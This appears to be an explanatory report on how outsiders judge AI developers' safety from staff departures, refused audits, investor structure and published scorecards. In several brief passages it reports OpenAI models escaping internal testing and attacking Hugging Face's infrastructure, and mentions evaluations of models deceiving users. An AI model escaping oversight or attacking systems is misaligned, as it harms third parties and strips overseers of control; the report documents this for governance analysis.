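# Weak governance signals at AI startups: safety staff departures, refused audits and venture capital pressure

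## AI startups, their investors and the outsiders who judge them

An AI startup is a company that grew on private investment and develops artificial intelligence or sells products based on it. Some have a handful of employees, while others are very large, such as OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Anthropic is now a borderline case because it began trading on a stock exchange on 19 November 2026, valued at $1.5 trillion, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic begins trading as a $1.5 trillion company in the biggest IPO* (2026). It still fits the definition because private investment funded its growth until then.

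The most capable AI models can harm people who never chose to use them. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a research review that drew on more than 100 experts, lists cyberattacks, help with biological weapons, and systems that escape human control among the risks. Companies can differ in how hard they look for such dangers before releasing a model. A company neglects safety when it does less to find and reduce serious risks than its own commitments or accepted practice require. Customers, regulators, insurers and citizens want to know which companies are neglectful, but hardly any of them can check. They rely on what they can see from outside: who quits, whom the company lets inspect its models, and who funds it.

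### From training to release

A modern AI model is a neural network, a very large web of simple, connected computing units. Each connection has a numerical strength, called a weight. Training means feeding the network examples and adjusting the weights when its output is wrong. According to Bengio and colleagues, the first stage, pre-training, takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Post-training then refines the model, for instance by rewarding the kinds of answers people prefer.

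Engineers save copies of a model's weights, called checkpoints, during training. Tests before release typically run on one of these checkpoints, according to *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), a paper from the London defence institute RUSI that Google supported. The version tested can therefore differ from the one customers get.

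The company next builds the model into a system, with a chat window, filters and links to other software. Its own staff often use the model before the public does. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) lists the jobs models do inside AI companies: research, programming, producing training data, testing other models, and keeping the infrastructure running. It quotes Anthropic's remark that its Mythos model was "widely used internally during the later stages of its development".

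*Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) argues that this private use matters to everyone else because the models a company uses internally shape what it can release next, and how soon. Models can also cause harm before they are released. In July 2026 Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models, detected an attack on its infrastructure. Days later OpenAI disclosed that its own models had escaped from internal testing and carried out the attack, as Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) recount in *AISN #78*.

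Companies guard a model's weights more closely than anything else they own. Anyone who has the weights can run, alter and study the model without asking its maker. Training a leading model to produce them costs hundreds of millions of dollars, and RAND, the American research institute, called them a developer's "crown jewels". *AI Security Priorities* (2026) warns that theft would also endanger the public, because many safeguards are in the weights themselves, and a thief could remove those safeguards and pass on an unrestricted copy. In February 2023 Meta sent its LLaMA model to approved researchers, and the full model, including its weights, then appeared on the file-sharing network BitTorrent, according to Hurel and colleagues. Some developers publish weights on purpose, but OpenAI and Anthropic keep those of their strongest models closed.

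Mehta (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*, relays a Financial Times report that security assessments put the defences of OpenAI and Anthropic at or below the third level of a five-level RAND scale. Brianna Rosen, a former White House security official who has studied the two companies, told the newspaper that better protection would mean isolating systems from outside networks and restricting what employees can access. These measures could also slow the companies' work.

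A company has a real reason to turn away an inspector who wants to examine its model's weights directly. But a company with something to hide can give the same reason, and an outsider who hears only the refusal can't easily tell which kind of company it is.

### What outsiders cannot see

AI companies release some of their strongest models late or never. Bengio and colleagues note that leading companies have internal systems more capable than any they sell. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), an early primer on these systems, acknowledged a "significant information gap" about how companies use them. People still complain about this gap. In *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, Patel (2026) proposed in December that no company should use a model to build its successor until the public has had access to that model for at least 90 days.

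Companies publish test results selectively. They release system cards, which describe a model's behaviour and risks. Many also publish a safety framework, which sets out the dangerous capabilities the company tests for and what it does when it finds them. Bengio and colleagues count twelve companies that issued or updated one in 2025. These documents are useful, but Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue in *Frontier AI Auditing* that public information rarely includes the precise conditions of a test or shows whether the company softened or withheld bad findings.

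Internal arguments leave even less of a public record. If a safety researcher asks for another month of testing and a manager refuses, the public normally learns of it only if an insider discloses it.

The law helps a little. California's SB 53 requires developers of the most advanced models to assess catastrophic risks from internal use and submit quarterly summaries. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for them to describe how they use a model to develop, oversee or test other models. Charnock and colleagues point out that neither text specifies which facts about internal use a company should disclose, or which of those it should make public.

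Companies have respectable motives for much of this secrecy. Training methods are trade secrets, and a detailed account of a model's safeguards would help people get around them. Charnock and colleagues also mention a less respectable motive, which is that a company could attract critics and regulators by admitting it has models that work with little human oversight.

### Who runs the company and who pays for it

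Founders start the company, usually lead it, and at first own most of it. A board of directors appoints and can dismiss the chief executive, and approves the largest decisions. Shareholders elect the directors, though their votes need not be proportional to the money they invested. The safety team's main job is to find, measure or reduce harm from the company's models. It runs tests, builds safeguards and gives advice, but executives normally decide when to release a model. Brundage and colleagues see a conflict of interest because the company that judges whether a model is safe enough is also pursuing capability, speed and market position. They describe pressure on safety teams to narrow their work or sign off early to meet a launch date.

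Anthropic, for example, has an unusual governance structure. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed before it sold shares to the public, identifies it as a public benefit corporation (PBC), a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' returns. Before the listing, its board had seven seats, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong by a pseudonymous writer, loops. Common shareholders elected two directors, both founders, and investors with voting preferred shares elected one. The Long Term Benefit Trust, a separate body with a single special share, could fill the other four seats but had left one vacant.

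One board seat in seven gives investors little power, although loops suspects that an unpublished agreement with them gives the seat's holder more. The plan for the listing also gave new public shareholders little say. *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) lists five classes of common stock, only one of them for sale. The seven co-founders would hold 50.1% of the votes on general matters through one special share, according to *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026). Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, read the filing as allowing founders and employees together to overrule the trust. Investors therefore have very little formal control over Anthropic, but the company has reason to care what they think because it will need billions more next year.

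Young AI companies usually get their money from venture capital. A venture fund pools money from pension schemes, universities and wealthy people, and buys shares in young private companies, hoping that a few will grow enough to make up for the many that fail. Companies raise this money in funding rounds, in which they issue new shares and sell them at a price negotiated with investors. That price implies a valuation for the whole company. For example, investors who pay $20 million for a fifth of the shares value the company at $100 million. The lead investor often gets a seat on the board. It also tends to get preferred shares, which entitle it to payment before ordinary shareholders if the company is taken over. A company that keeps growing raises further rounds, ideally at higher valuations, and each round shrinks the percentage that earlier owners hold. The fund's gains exist only on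 paper until it sells its shares, which it usually does when a larger firm buys the company or when the company lists on a stock exchange. People disagree about whether the fund's need to sell makes AI companies hurry.

Anthropic's listing raised a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Employees could sell 10% of their shares on the first day, as Dina (2026) reported in *'An important barometer for investors' AI appetite'*. Mowshowitz puts the amount that the company had already raised by October at $141 billion. Ordinary venture funds do not invest that much by themselves, and technology corporations such as Amazon and Google supplied part of the money. At the largest companies, "venture capital pressure" therefore comes partly from other kinds of investors.

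### Evaluations and audits

People often use "evaluation" and "audit" interchangeably. An evaluation tests what a model can do or tends to do, for example whether it can plan a cyberattack, or whether it deceives its users when that is to its advantage. The test can be run by the company itself or by an outside body, such as the non-profit METR or the British government's AI Security Institute, which assessed 30 models between 2023 and 2025.

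An audit is an outside check of a company's safety claims and practices against a standard, using non-public information. Some writers, including Bengio and colleagues, also count internal reviews. If a company promises to test every model for help with biological weapons and to hold back any that fails, an evaluator runs the test on the model, while an auditor checks whether the company ran its own test on the right checkpoint, who read the result, and whether anyone had the authority to stop the release and used it. Brundage and colleagues insist on this wider view because a model can do damage without ever going on sale, and because risk also comes from a company's computers, security and decision-making, which a clean evaluation of one model reveals little about.

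Most outside scrutiny of AI companies falls well short of an audit in this sense. According to Brundage and colleagues, most of it relies on public information and on products that anyone can use. When a developer gives assessors more access, it does so under individual contracts whose terms the public rarely sees, and it can strongly influence what they examine, when they examine it and what they publish.

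It is hard to say when a company has refused an audit. The European code of practice commits its signatories to give independent evaluators "sufficient access", but Hurel and colleagues report that nobody has settled what that means. A company may call itself open because it lets testers send questions to a finished model, while another that offers more may still face complaints that it shut people out.

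### Governance signals

A governance signal is a fact about a company that outsiders can see and use to infer how it handles safety. Examples are the resignation of a head of safety, a rejected request for an audit, and a new investor on the board. Some organisations combine dozens of such facts into scorecards.

How much a signal should change anyone's mind depends on its likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the signal is at a neglectful company than at a careful one. If the head of safety quit in a given year at 30 of every 100 neglectful companies and at 10 of every 100 careful ones, the ratio would be three. Someone who had thought one company in ten was neglectful should then raise that estimate to one in four for a company whose head of safety quit. That company would still be more likely careful than not. If heads of safety quit equally often at both kinds of company,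 the ratio is one and a resignation is not evidence either way.

Written promises tend to score poorly on this measure. Brundage and colleagues observe that a less cautious developer can make much the same safety claims as a responsible one, at lower cost. Staff departures and refused audits attract attention partly because companies do not use them to advertise themselves, but that alone does not give them high ratios.

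Three questions follow. Do safety staff leave neglectful companies more often than careful ones? Do neglectful companies refuse or restrict outside access more often? And does venture funding make companies release models faster? The third question is about cause because nearly every AI startup has investors, so having them can hardly distinguish careful companies from neglectful ones, and because critics of venture capital claim that the money changes what a company does.

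The evidence on safety staff departures, refused audits and venture capital pressure comes mostly from a few large companies, mainly OpenAI and Anthropic. Few firms can spend hundreds of millions of dollars training a model, and outsiders focus on those that do. Brundage and colleagues, for example, confine their audit proposals to developers whose systems are within a year of the state of the art. A firm of twenty people that builds a product on another company's model may have no safety team to lose and no auditor asking for access. A lack of reports about such a firm therefore doesn't show how careful it is, and findings about OpenAI may not apply to it.

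## Which indicators outsiders use to judge an AI developer's safety

Safety staff departures, refused audits and venture funding are a small part of what outsiders look at. People who grade AI companies also read their safety documents, compare test results, check whistleblowing rules, and track accidents and broken promises. At least four groups have used this information to score several companies side by side. Their scorecards show how much weight they give to a resignation or a refused audit, and whether anyone has checked that this weight is justified.

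### The facts outsiders collect

Outsiders watch who leaves a company, especially from its safety team. They tend to read a resignation as a hint that someone with inside knowledge has lost faith in how the company handles risk. They also look at how the company treats staff who stay and complain. A good whistleblowing policy lets employees report dangers anonymously and forbids managers to punish them, which suggests that senior leaders can learn of problems. Outsiders also look for non-disparagement agreements, which forbid people to criticise a current or former employer, because these suggest that the public will have trouble finding out about problems.

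Outsiders look at which testers a company lets in before a release, how long they get, which version of the model they see and whether they may publish their findings. Generous access suggests the company expects its claims to survive checking. Outsiders also read the company's test reports, usually in system cards, to see which dangers it looked for and how hard it tried to elicit them. A detailed report of a tough test counts in the company's favour, although the company chose the test and wrote the report.

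According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, safety frameworks commonly include test schedules, internal and external oversight, and a commitment to halt development if a dangerous capability appears before the protections are ready. Several companies have weakened that last commitment. Outsiders can compare a company's conduct with its framework, and they often learn more from a broken promise than from the promise itself. Elon Musk's xAI promised in its framework to share test results, then released its Grok 4 model without a model card, the document that would have contained them. According to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025), xAI's draft framework had also set specific capability thresholds. Grok 4 exceeded the ones for cyberattacks, and the final version of the framework, from August 2025, left the thresholds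 out.

Outsiders use a company's ownership and legal mandate to try to judge whether its directors could put safety ahead of returns if the two conflicted. Incidents, such as lawsuits over deaths or a model's escape from a test, are the closest indicator of what everyone cares about. But they are rare, and a company with hundreds of millions of users will have more of them in the news than a little-known company that takes less care.

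### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology, publishes the broadest scorecard. The fourth edition of its *AI Safety Index*, released in July 2026, grades nine companies. The institute hopes that comparable grades will put reputational pressure on companies whose incentives may favour profit over safety.

The institute's staff gathered evidence on 37 indicators in six domains until 3 June 2026, using company documents, news reports, benchmark results and a 35-question survey. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and Z.ai answered the survey, but Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI did not. Seven outside experts in AI and its governance graded the domains they knew best, using the American scale on which an A is worth 4 points, a C is worth 2 and an F is worth 0. They judged companies against written standards,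 so every company could pass or all could fail. Each expert decided how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averaged the experts' grades within each domain, then averaged the six domain grades.

| Company | Overall | Risk assessment | Current harms | Safety frameworks | Existential safety | Governance | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | C+ | B- | B- | D+ | B | B+ |
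| OpenAI | C (2.28) | C+ | C | C+ | D+ | C | B- |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | C+ | C | C | D | C- | B- |
| Meta | D+ (1.32) | D+ | D- | C- | F | D+ | D+ |
| Z.ai | D- (0.88) | F | C- | D- | F | F | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- (0.87) | F | C- | D- | F | D- | D |
| xAI | F (0.65) | D- | F | D | F | F | D |
| DeepSeek | F (0.47) | F | D- | F | F | F | D- |
| Mistral | F (0.33) | F | F | F | F | F | D- |

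"Existential safety", which covers plans for controlling future systems that match or exceed human abilities, is the industry's weakest domain. The failing companies are xAI in the United States, DeepSeek in China and Mistral in France.

Departures have little effect on these grades. They fall under reporting culture, one of four indicators in the governance domain. Reviewers consider six kinds of evidence for this indicator: whistleblowing cases, the use of restrictive agreements, signals from leaders, outside evidence on whether staff feel safe to speak, leaks, and departures linked to safety governance. If reviewers weighted every indicator in a domain equally, and every kind of evidence within an indicator, departures would make up 1/144 of the overall grade. The institute also asks reviewers to give evidence from the last 24 months twice the weight of older evidence.

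The 2026 evidence sheet lists few departures. For OpenAI, it repeats an earlier edition's mention of "safety-driven resignations" and adds the dismissal of one executive in January. It names nobody who resigned from any of the nine companies over safety in 2026. The entries for DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral report no public record of whistleblowing or retaliation, and the reviewers disagreed about how to interpret that. Some found nothing to evaluate, while others noted that there were no documented failures either. All three companies got an F for governance.

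External testing has a bigger role. Three of the six risk assessment indicators concern outsiders, and the domain's grading scale also mentions external review. A B allows for "limited external review", a C for "little external input", and a D means no external review. One indicator is whether a company hires independent experts to check its safety tests and its reading of the results, which is close to an audit. All nine companies are marked "Not Mentioned" on it, so it doesn't currently distinguish careful companies from neglectful ones. An Illinois law, SB 315, should change that by requiring large developers to hire an outside auditor every year from 2028.

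Outside testing before release separates the companies better. OpenAI named the American and British government institutes and several private laboratories as testers. It offered testers a version of the model without the training that makes it refuse harmful requests, and gave at least one of them more than two weeks of continuous access. It also disclosed that the model was widely used inside the company before this testing ended. Anthropic's entry lists one outside tester, the British AI Security Institute. Google DeepMind named three firms and published its own summary of what they found. Z.ai answered that it had commissioned no such tests, and the evidence sheet records no public mention of any at DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud or Mistral. The reviewers ranked OpenAI first in the domain, though OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all received a C+. One reviewer complained that Anthropic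 had "no independent audit and minimal external footprint".

No indicator counts how many testers a company refused. The evidence sheets record only the testing that took place, so a company that turned away five testers and accepted one would look the same as a company that accepted the only tester who asked. Because the reviewers choose their own weights and the institute keeps their individual grades confidential, outsiders cannot work out how much an extra tester affects a company's grade.

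The sheet contains little about investors and doesn't list a company's venture investors or their rights. The ownership indicator covers whether a company's legal structure lets it put safety above short-term financial pressure, and for six of the nine companies the entry amounts to "for-profit company". The entries for Anthropic and OpenAI are longer because both have unusual structures. xAI's entry shows why readers shouldn't infer much from a legal form. The company became a benefit corporation in April 2023, dropped that status in May 2024 and continued to claim it in court.

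### Scoring promises and disclosure

Stelling and colleagues, who work at the non-profit SaferAI, examine only what a company's safety framework commits it to. They scored the twelve companies that published one after the AI Seoul Summit of 2024, using 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation, nuclear power and banking. The criteria cover how a company identifies, analyses and treats risks and how it governs the whole process, with equal weight for each of these four parts. They scored each criterion from 0% to 100%, giving more credit for a firm "we will" than for "we may consider".

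Anthropic scored highest with 34%, followed by OpenAI with 33%. The median was 18%, and Cohere, a Canadian company, scored lowest with 8%. These are low scores against a deliberately demanding standard. But a company that copied its competitors' best clause on every criterion would score 54%, so much of the shortfall comes from companies not making commitments that a rival has already made.

G42, a company from the United Arab Emirates, scored 90% on external audits because it promises one every year. Stelling and colleagues disclose that SaferAI helped write G42's framework, which is a reason for some caution about G42's third place overall. Anthropic scored 75% for a roughly annual outside review that covers only whether it followed its own procedures. OpenAI scored 50%, mainly for outside checks on its security and safeguards, and Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and xAI each scored 10%.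 All twelve companies scored zero on a related criterion, which is whether a company promises to let outside evaluators write their reports without interference.

Another criterion is "speak-up culture", meaning whether staff can report problems safely. Anthropic and G42 scored 90%, Microsoft and xAI 75%, OpenAI 25%, and most of the others 10% or less. Anthropic scored highly because it promised an anonymous reporting channel, protection from retaliation, and not to use non-disparagement terms that would discourage staff from raising safety concerns in public. Staff departures cannot affect these scores, because Stelling and colleagues assess only the text of the frameworks.

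*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) examines whether 16 companies kept the eight commitments they had signed between July 2023 and July 2024, on matters such as testing by outsiders, protecting model weights and reporting a model's limits. Wang and colleagues divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, then searched each company's own publications up to the end of 2024 for evidence of a yes. OpenAI scored 83%, Apple 13%, and the average was 53%. Protection of unreleased model weights scored lowest, with an average of 17% and 11 companies at zero.

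That zero means only that the search found no adequate public evidence of protection. A company with excellent security that it never describes gets the same score as one with no security. The commitment also hardly applies to some of the signatories, because they mostly don't develop models.

Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) measure only disclosure in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, the third edition of a project that began in 2023. They contacted 23 companies and scored 13 on 100 indicators, many of them about training data, computing power, energy and how people use the model. The average score was about 41 out of 100, down from 58 in 2024. IBM scored 95, the highest in the project's history, while xAI and the image-generation company Midjourney scored 14. Among the six companies that all three editions cover, Meta and OpenAI fell from first and second in 2023 to last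 and second to last in 2025.

The average fell partly because Wan and colleagues rewrote the indicators, making the test harder, and added companies. In 2024 every scored company submitted its own report, but in 2025 the researchers had to gather the information themselves for six of the 13. Some of the decline also reflects reduced disclosure. In 2024 AI21 Labs, an Israeli company and one of the top scorers, disclosed the computing power and energy used for its model, but it no longer does.

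### How far the scorecards agree

| Company | Future of Life Institute | Stelling and colleagues | Wan and colleagues | Wang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 34% | middle group | at least 60% |
| OpenAI | C | 33% | middle group | 83% (highest) |
| Google or Google DeepMind | C | 20% | middle group | at least 60% |
| Meta | D+ | 21% | middle group | at least 60% |
| xAI | F | 16% | 14 of 100 | not scored |
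| DeepSeek | F | no framework | middle group | not scored |
| Mistral | F | no framework | bottom group | not scored |
| IBM | not graded | not scored | 95 of 100 (highest) | outside the top six |

The two scorecards that concentrate on severe risks rank the five companies they share in the same order, except that Meta scores one percentage point above Google DeepMind in the framework study. This agreement is weaker confirmation than it seems, because the Future of Life Institute took its framework indicators and the evidence behind them from SaferAI.

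Developers rank differently depending on what is measured. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for leading developers, ranked highest for keeping their White House commitments, but the five of them in the transparency index all ranked in the middle. Wan and colleagues suspect that large companies want to avoid an embarrassingly low rank and see little to gain from a high one. IBM has the highest transparency score any company has received, but it scored zero for documenting how it protects model weights.

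Indicators can give opposite verdicts even on a single topic. xAI's 75% for speak-up culture rests on a promise in its framework to protect whistleblowers, including those who go to government agencies. The Future of Life Institute rated whistleblowing policies on 29 features, such as who may report, how quickly the company must reply and who investigates. xAI averaged 1.0 out of 10, compared with 5.7 for Anthropic, 5.6 for Google, 5.4 for OpenAI and 4.7 for Meta. Both results can be right, because a company can promise to protect whistleblowers and publish almost nothing about how it would do so, but either result alone would give a reader the wrong idea of xAI.

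### Paperwork and practice

All four scorecards rely heavily on what companies write about themselves. Wang and colleagues deliberately excluded leaks, press reports and outside analysis so that each company would control its own score. OpenAI's 83% covers a period in which staff resigned over safety and publicly fought the company over non-disparagement terms, but those events could not lower its score. Wan and colleagues found that companies that prepared their own reports scored considerably higher, so their index partly measures how much effort companies put into it.

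Stelling and colleagues acknowledge the same weakness in their method. It can underrate a company that does good work but writes little down, and overrate one that promises much but doesn't follow through. They add that outsiders cannot distinguish the two without independent auditing.

The AI Safety Index comes closer to measuring what companies do in practice. Four of its indicators are scores on safety benchmarks that outside researchers maintain, and the indicators for incidents and reporting culture draw on journalism and court cases. This outside evidence can change a grade. Meta's whistleblowing policy scored only a little below OpenAI's, but the reviewers marked Meta down because it was enforcing a non-disparagement agreement against a former policy director, Sarah Wynn-Williams, at $50,000 per breach. Still, the institute acknowledges that it can't verify companies' claims and has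 to assume that official reports are truthful.

Cooperation affects the grades as well. Google DeepMind has no public whistleblowing policy, and its 5.6 depends a good deal on its survey answers. Completing the survey is also one of the 37 indicators. xAI answered the survey for the previous edition but not for this one, and its overall score fell from 1.23 in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) to 0.65. Some of the drop reflects xAI's conduct, since reviewers cited reports that people had used Grok to make sexual images of minors. Not answering the survey may also have lowered the score, but the published grades don't separate the two effects.

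The obvious way to test a scorecard is to check whether companies with low scores later have more accidents, but none of the four publications reports doing this. The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face by escaped OpenAI models allows a rough check of one case. The institute had stopped collecting evidence in early June, so the attack did not influence its grades. OpenAI ranked second overall and first in risk assessment, so anyone relying on the grades would have expected an incident at another company first.

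The written comments were more useful. Reviewers objected that OpenAI's outside tests ended only after a period of broad internal use, so staff were already working with a model that outsiders had largely not examined. They were focusing on roughly the right stage of a model's life. But OpenAI drew this criticism because it had said when its tests took place, while the entries for Anthropic and Google DeepMind did not specify the timing.

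One case can't validate or discredit a scorecard, and later editions will be harder to test. The 2026 index added past incidents as an indicator, so if companies with low grades have new accidents, that could simply be because companies with past accidents tend to have more.

### Companies without a grade

The four scorecards cover 27 companies. Only Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI appear in all four, and 14 companies, including several startups, appear in just one. Midjourney and Writer have only a transparency score. Magic, a coding startup, has only a framework score (11%), and Inflection and Stability AI have only a score for their White House commitments.

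Other startups receive no grade at all. MiniMax and 01.AI, two Chinese startups, promised at the Seoul summit to publish safety frameworks. Stelling and colleagues list them among the companies that had not done so and give them no score. As a result, Cohere ranks last for publishing a thin framework, while companies that broke their promise to publish one are left out of the ranking. None of the four scorecards grades Character.AI either, although lawsuits over deaths and self-harm allegedly linked to its chatbot counted against Google DeepMind in the AI Safety Index.

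The selection rules explain most of this. The Future of Life Institute picks companies mainly by how capable their models are, SaferAI can assess only companies that have published a framework, and the commitments study covers only companies that signed. A startup that builds a product on someone else's model meets none of these conditions.

Adding small companies to the existing scorecards wouldn't work well, because many of the criteria would not apply to them. Wang and colleagues found this problem among their sixteen signatories and recommended tailoring commitments to a company's place in the supply chain. No one has yet done that for small startups, so an outsider who hears that one has lost its only safety researcher has no score to compare the news with.

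## The case for reading departures and refused audits as warnings

Outsiders with no scorecard to consult have to judge a company from the news. Many people take it as a warning when a safety researcher quits in protest or a company turns an auditor away. They argue that quitting in protest is a sacrifice people seldom make unless they mean it, and that a company with good results would normally want to show them.

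### What a protest resignation reveals

Safety staff know things that outsiders don't. Eleven current and former employees of OpenAI and two of Google DeepMind made this point in a June 2024 open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Hilton, Kokotajlo and colleagues, 2024). They wrote that AI companies hold a lot of private information about what their systems can do and how well their protective measures work, and that the public can't rely on all companies to share it. Confidentiality agreements kept employees from raising concerns with anyone but the company. Whistleblower laws offered little help because they mainly protect people who report illegal acts, and many of the risks that worried the signers weren't covered by any law.

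The letter asked companies for four commitments: to stop banning or punishing criticism about risks, to set up an anonymous channel to the board, regulators and an independent body, to let staff raise concerns openly, and not to retaliate against anyone who publishes confidential information about risks after other channels have failed. Six of the thirteen signatories withheld their names, including all four who still worked at OpenAI.

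In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman argued that people in a declining organisation can complain (voice) or leave (exit), and that loyalty makes them put off leaving. The letter's signers wanted more room for voice. When a company restricts voice, the public mostly sees exits, and a loyal employee who leaves has probably tried complaining first. Hirschman also worried that the members who care most about quality tend to leave early, so the organisation loses its best critics. If so, a safety researcher's departure can reveal a company's neglect and also make it worse.

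An outsider still has to decide whether to believe the person who left. One argument for doing so borrows from Michael Spence's work on signalling, which, as Milgrom (1981) recounts in *Good News and Bad News*, treated higher education as a way for talented workers to show employers their talent. A degree is evidence of talent because less talented workers find it harder to earn, so fewer of them try. Protest resignations could sort employees in a similar way. Employees who have seen serious neglect may accept a large loss to leave, while those who merely dislike their manager probably won't. If the loss is large enough to deter the second group but not the first, only the first group resigns in protest.

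Researchers can lose a lot by leaving. AI companies pay them partly in shares that they earn over several years, and those who leave usually forfeit any they haven't yet earned. They also lose their say in how the company builds its next model, and the letter's signers feared retaliation too. But some people are rewarded with public attention, which surged after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 over the risk of human extinction, according to *Anthropic Researcher's Resignation Propels AI Risk into the Public Eye* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026), although chief executives' calls for a slowdown added to it. The argument works only if researchers lose more by leaving than they gain.

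A made-up example shows how much it matters that staff lose something by quitting in protest. Suppose that in a year 8 of every 100 safety staff at a neglectful company conclude that it is neglecting safety, and 2 of every 100 at a careful company wrongly conclude the same. At each company, another 4 would like a public quarrel for other reasons. If quitting in protest involved no loss, 12 would quit at the neglectful company and 6 at the careful one, a likelihood ratio of two. If the loss deters only the 4 who want a quarrel, the numbers fall to 8 and 2, and the ratio rises to four.

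The cost rules out people who are insincere, but not the 2 who are sincere but mistaken. The argument therefore also depends on safety staff being good judges of their employer. Its defenders can point out that these staff run the tests and attend the meetings, and that any bias probably favours the company, because people don't like to think their own work is dangerous.

In *Bengio: 'If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies'* (2026), an October appeal to researchers, deep learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio admits that he was once biased, believing what he needed to believe to keep doing work he loved. He now argues that safety work inside the companies isn't slowing a dangerous race enough, partly because it sometimes conflicts with releasing the next model. He thinks the chief executives talk about the danger but don't act on it, and that regulation won't arrive in time. He grants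 that people who stay have real reasons, since they have far more information and resources than the public. He is also recruiting researchers for efforts such as LawZero, his non-profit, to which Canada and Germany have committed more than $200 million.

Most safety staff have not left, but this is weak evidence that things are not so bad, because those who stay may be worried too. Bengio cites Coxon's description of former colleagues who had accepted that the race was happening and "put their head down", even if they thought it might well end in disaster. If that is accurate, several worried people stayed for each one who resigned in protest.

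This reply is only partly right, because if protest resignations are evidence of neglect, a year without any must be at least slight evidence of care. In the earlier example, with the higher cost and a safety team of ten who decide independently, a neglectful company would get through the year without a protest resignation 43% of the time, and a careful one 82% of the time. A quiet year should therefore make an outsider somewhat more confident in the company, though one resignation should move the estimate further in the other direction.

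People who leave don't always mean to single out their employer. Benton (2026), in *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, writes that competition pushes every leading company to invest too little in safety, and that Anthropic has avoided an incident as severe as the Hugging Face attack partly through luck. According to Fortune (2026), Coxon said of OpenAI and Anthropic that "neither company is acting responsibly". Coxon said OpenAI's staff had not taken in how much was at stake, while Anthropic's understood the risks and raced anyway. Such explanations can be more informative than the departure alone. Bengio's appeal may make departures less informative, because it is addressed to staff at all the leading companies, and anyone who follows it could be leaving a relatively careful one.

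### What a refused audit reveals

The argument about refusals comes from the economics of selling. In *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, Grossman (1981) asked whether a seller who knows a product is poor can fool buyers by keeping quiet. In his example, a box can hold up to 100 apples, and the seller knows how many are inside. The seller may say nothing but can't lie. If the label is blank, a sensible buyer concludes the box is empty, because a seller with even three apples would have gained by writing "at least three". The buyer also takes "at least six" to mean exactly six, because a seller with seven would have written "at least seven".

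The same reasoning applies to audits if an audit gives each company a safety score. Suppose companies' true scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100, and outsiders at first assume that a company refusing an audit would score the average, 50. Every company above 50 then does better by accepting an audit. Once those companies have accepted, the ones still refusing average 25, so outsiders lower their assumption to 25, and every company above 25 wants an audit too.

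| Step | Score outsiders assume for a company that refuses | Companies that now gain from an audit | Companies still refusing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | above 50 | 0 to 50 |
| 2 | 25 | above 25 | 0 to 25 |
| 3 | 12.5 | above 12.5 | 0 to 12.5 |
| 4 | 6.25 | above 6.25 | 0 to 6.25 |

After seven steps, only companies with scores below 1 still refuse. Economists call this unravelling. It needn't take any time, because a company that can follow the reasoning will accept the audit at once. It doesn't require competitors either, and Grossman found it remarkable that even a monopolist whose customers had no experience of its products would disclose everything.

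A refusal is still some evidence of neglect even if the process stops early. Suppose it stops after the first step, and companies scoring below 25 count as neglectful and the rest as careful. All the neglectful companies refuse, as do the third of careful companies that score between 25 and 50. A neglectful company is therefore three times as likely to refuse as a careful one.

Milgrom reached the same result with a model in which one side chooses what evidence to show and the other decides how to act on it. His examples include a regulated firm trying to influence a regulator, which is close to the position of an AI company. The decision-maker's best policy is to assume that anything withheld is very unfavourable, which Milgrom calls "extreme skepticism". In a second version, the buyer can take in only some of the seller's data. The seller reports the most favourable items, and the buyer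 assumes that the rest are no better than the worst one reported. A reader could treat a system card the same way, and assume that if a company ran forty comparable tests and published ten, the other thirty went no better than the worst of the ten.

Partial access invites similar suspicion. If a company announces an outside test without saying who ran it, on which version of the model or for how long, a sceptic assumes the weakest test that fits the announcement, just as a sceptical buyer reads a seller's "at least six" as six.

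This holds only if the company knows how safe its practices are and can prove it truthfully at no cost, and if outsiders can tell when it is holding something back. A refusal meets the last condition only when it is public, because outsiders need to know that somebody asked for an audit. Real audits also cost money and can expose secrets, which gives even careful companies a reason to refuse.

The AI industry has clearly not unravelled, since none of the nine companies in the AI Safety Index reports independent checks of its safety tests. If the conditions for unravelling held, the best of the nine would have commissioned checks to stand out, and the others would have had to follow. Perhaps such checks cost too much, or perhaps customers and investors don't assume the worst about companies that avoid them, so those companies lose nothing. If the second explanation is right, outsiders could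 get companies to open up if enough of them became suspicious. In the meantime, a refusal is most informative when a competitor has accepted much the same request.

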